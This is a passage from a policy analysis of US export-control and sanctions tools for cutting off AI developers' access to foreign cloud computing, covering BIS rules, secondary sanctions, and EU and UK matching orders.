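China objected the day after BIS released the rule. A foreign ministry spokesman called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, and said the rule went against an understanding between the two countries' leaders. Neither ministry said what China would do. Malaysia and Indonesia were more cooperative.

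The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which surprised American specialists. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. The Treasury's role is consistent with its Secretary's complaints that Commerce had been slow to act against Megaspeed. But BIS will interpret the rule and decide licence applications, so its officials could still make the restriction stricter or looser than the Treasury intended.

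Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about BIS's capacity to enforce the rule, its choice of countries and the cost to companies. Capacity may be the most serious problem. In 2023 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. It may have more now, but inspectors who count a data centre's chips still won't learn who is using them over the internet. They would need customer records from the operator, which may know only a reseller's name.

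The US government has threatened to punish countries as well as companies. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status in the export-control system. This gives a government such as Malaysia's a reason to inspect data centres itself, and it has far more staff in the country than BIS does. However, a host government may prefer to overlook evasion by a few large tenants if they bring investment and Washington seems unlikely to notice.

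Enforcement will probably work best against operators that want to grow. An operator that applies for new chips every few months has to answer BIS's questions each time, and its competitors may report it if it lies. An operator that already has all the chips it wants can hide a Chinese tenant for much longer.

### The conditions on chips sold to China

Ten months before it restricted rentals abroad, the government had made it easier to sell some of the same chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. The change applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100.

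The exporter must first meet several conditions. An American laboratory must test the chips, and the total computing power of a product's exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of that shipped to American customers for domestic use. BIS also requires detailed checks on anyone who will use the chips remotely.

The buyer must have rigorous KYC procedures, and the exporter must describe them to BIS. The exporter must also list all intended cloud users that are located or headquartered in, or have an ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The buyer may not give access to military users, weapons programmes or companies on the Entity List.

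If the buyer rents out the chips, the conditions also cover the models that its customers train on them. The buyer needs BIS's permission to transfer those models' weights to any user not listed in the licence application. It also may not give a prohibited user remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

| | January 2026 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | China and Macau | Data centres outside the United States |
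| Customers of concern | Military, weapons and Entity List users | Any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country |
| Amount that triggers the checks | Any amount | More than 12,000,000 TPP |
| Who must check | The exporter, through the buyer | Exporters, data centres and chip factories |

Under the two rules, a Chinese cloud company could get a licence for H200s in Shanghai and rent them to Chinese developers, while a Malaysian company would need a licence to offer the same developers 760 H200s. If BIS grants many licences for China and Beijing lets companies buy the chips, Chinese developers could replace some of the computing power they lose abroad. BIS would also have much less control over the chips in China, because it can't send inspectors there without China's consent.

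The list of cloud users is the most useful part of the January rule for a cutoff. A government that orders a cutoff needs to know which hosts serve the developer, and the list gives BIS some of that information before the chips leave the United States. BIS could require the same list from foreign data centres as a condition of their licences under section 744.24. Hosts would have to update it whenever their customers changed, because an accurate list may be useless within months.

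### Sanctions on foreign hosts

Secondary sanctions can reach hosts that don't need American chips. With these sanctions, the government threatens a foreign company with penalties for dealing with a sanctioned person, even if the dealings take place entirely outside American jurisdiction. OFAC can't fine a company outside its jurisdiction, but it can add that company to its sanctions list.

Many sanctions orders, including the cyber order, let the Treasury list anyone who has materially supported a blocked person or provided services to one. If a listed developer moved from its American cloud to a provider in Johor, OFAC could warn the provider that it would be listed too unless it stopped serving the developer. The provider might be earning $29 million a month from the developer, but if listed it would lose American suppliers, dollar payments and probably its bank loans. Most commercial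 providers would drop the developer well before OFAC acted.

The provider may come under ordinary American sanctions if the developer pays in dollars. Large dollar payments between foreign companies usually pass through banks in the United States, and IEEPA forbids causing someone else, such as one of those banks, to violate sanctions. In 2017 CSE Global, a Singapore technology company, and one of its subsidiaries agreed to pay OFAC about $12 million over 104 dollar payments connected with work in Iran. A cloud provider could avoid this by accepting another currency, but it would still risk being added to a sanctions list.

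The Treasury can also threaten foreign banks with sanctions. In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Many Chinese banks became reluctant to take Russian payments, and Chinese exports to Russia were about 16% lower in March 2024 than a year earlier. Companies then found smaller banks and other ways to pay, and exports rose slightly over 2024 as a whole. A few months of payment problems would damage a training run more than trade, because a host can't easily keep a large cluster running while bills go unpaid.

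Threats of secondary sanctions are less credible against companies that many others depend on. In September 2019 the US Treasury listed a tanker company belonging to COSCO, the Chinese state shipping group, for carrying Iranian oil. The price of hiring large tankers rose sharply as oil companies avoided COSCO's ships, and the Treasury removed the company from its list four months later. Listing one of China's largest cloud companies could do far more damage, including to American companies that use its services in China.

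Export controls can also reach hosts that use Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Huawei AI chips without its permission could violate the regulations, because Huawei had probably designed or produced them with American technology. But BIS can't cut off the supply of those chips as it can with Nvidia's, so sanctions would be the stronger threat.

### Matching orders by allies

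A local order is easier to enforce than an American threat, because local officials can inspect the data centre and local courts can punish its managers. A local order can also cover providers with no American chips, loans or customers. But each government has to find its own legal basis for the order and agree that the developer is dangerous.

The European Union has issued a service ban close to what a cutoff would need. Its nineteenth package of sanctions against Russia, adopted on 23 October 2025, prohibits providing AI services and high-performance computing to the Russian government or to companies established in Russia. The ban includes access to AI models, access to platforms for training them, and rental of AI chips. It is a better parallel for stopping AI training than the American ban of 2024, which mostly covers IT services and business software.

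The ban applies to European companies wherever they operate, and to foreign companies for the business they do in the EU. The German subsidiary of an American cloud provider must therefore comply. European parent companies must also make their best efforts to keep their foreign subsidiaries from undermining EU sanctions. This duty is less strict than a direct ban on the subsidiary, but stricter than American rules that don't cover foreign subsidiaries.

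Like the November rule, the EU ban applies to a class of customers and requires no proof that a particular model is dangerous. But it depends on where the customer is established, so a Russian company's subsidiary in Kazakhstan could argue that the ban doesn't cover it. The November rule would cover that subsidiary because its parent is Russian. There is little evidence of the EU ban's effect, because most Russian companies had already moved to domestic clouds.

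The EU is also slow. The European Commission proposed the nineteenth sanctions package on 19 September 2025, and governments took 34 days to agree, long enough for a customer to finish a month-long training run. Sanctions need the approval of all 27 member states, any of which can delay an order to win concessions on something else. Agreeing on criteria in advance would save time, but adding a name would still require unanimity.

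Britain has a better procedure for emergencies, which lets a minister quickly sanction someone whom the United States, the EU, Canada or Australia has already sanctioned under similar rules. The listing lasts for 56 days, and the minister can extend it once for another 56 days while officials prepare a full case. A British cloud provider could therefore come under a matching order within days of a US order, if Britain already had suitable sanctions regulations.

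Malaysia says it recognises only sanctions approved by the UN Security Council, where China and Russia have vetoes. Its government still told data centres to comply with the November rule, because they need American chips. So Washington may get more cooperation in Southeast Asia by requiring it for chip licences than by asking for formal sanctions.

If every provider outside China refused a developer, for whatever reason, the developer could still turn to Chinese-owned machines, which make up about 5% of the world's AI computing power, or about 855,000 H100-equivalents. If 45% were for rent and 5% of those were free, as in the earlier estimate, about 19,000 would be available that month. The largest free cluster might have 1,900 chips. A run that takes 30 days on 20,000 H100s would take more than ten months there. A Chinese developer could get many more chips, because its government could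 make other customers give theirs up.
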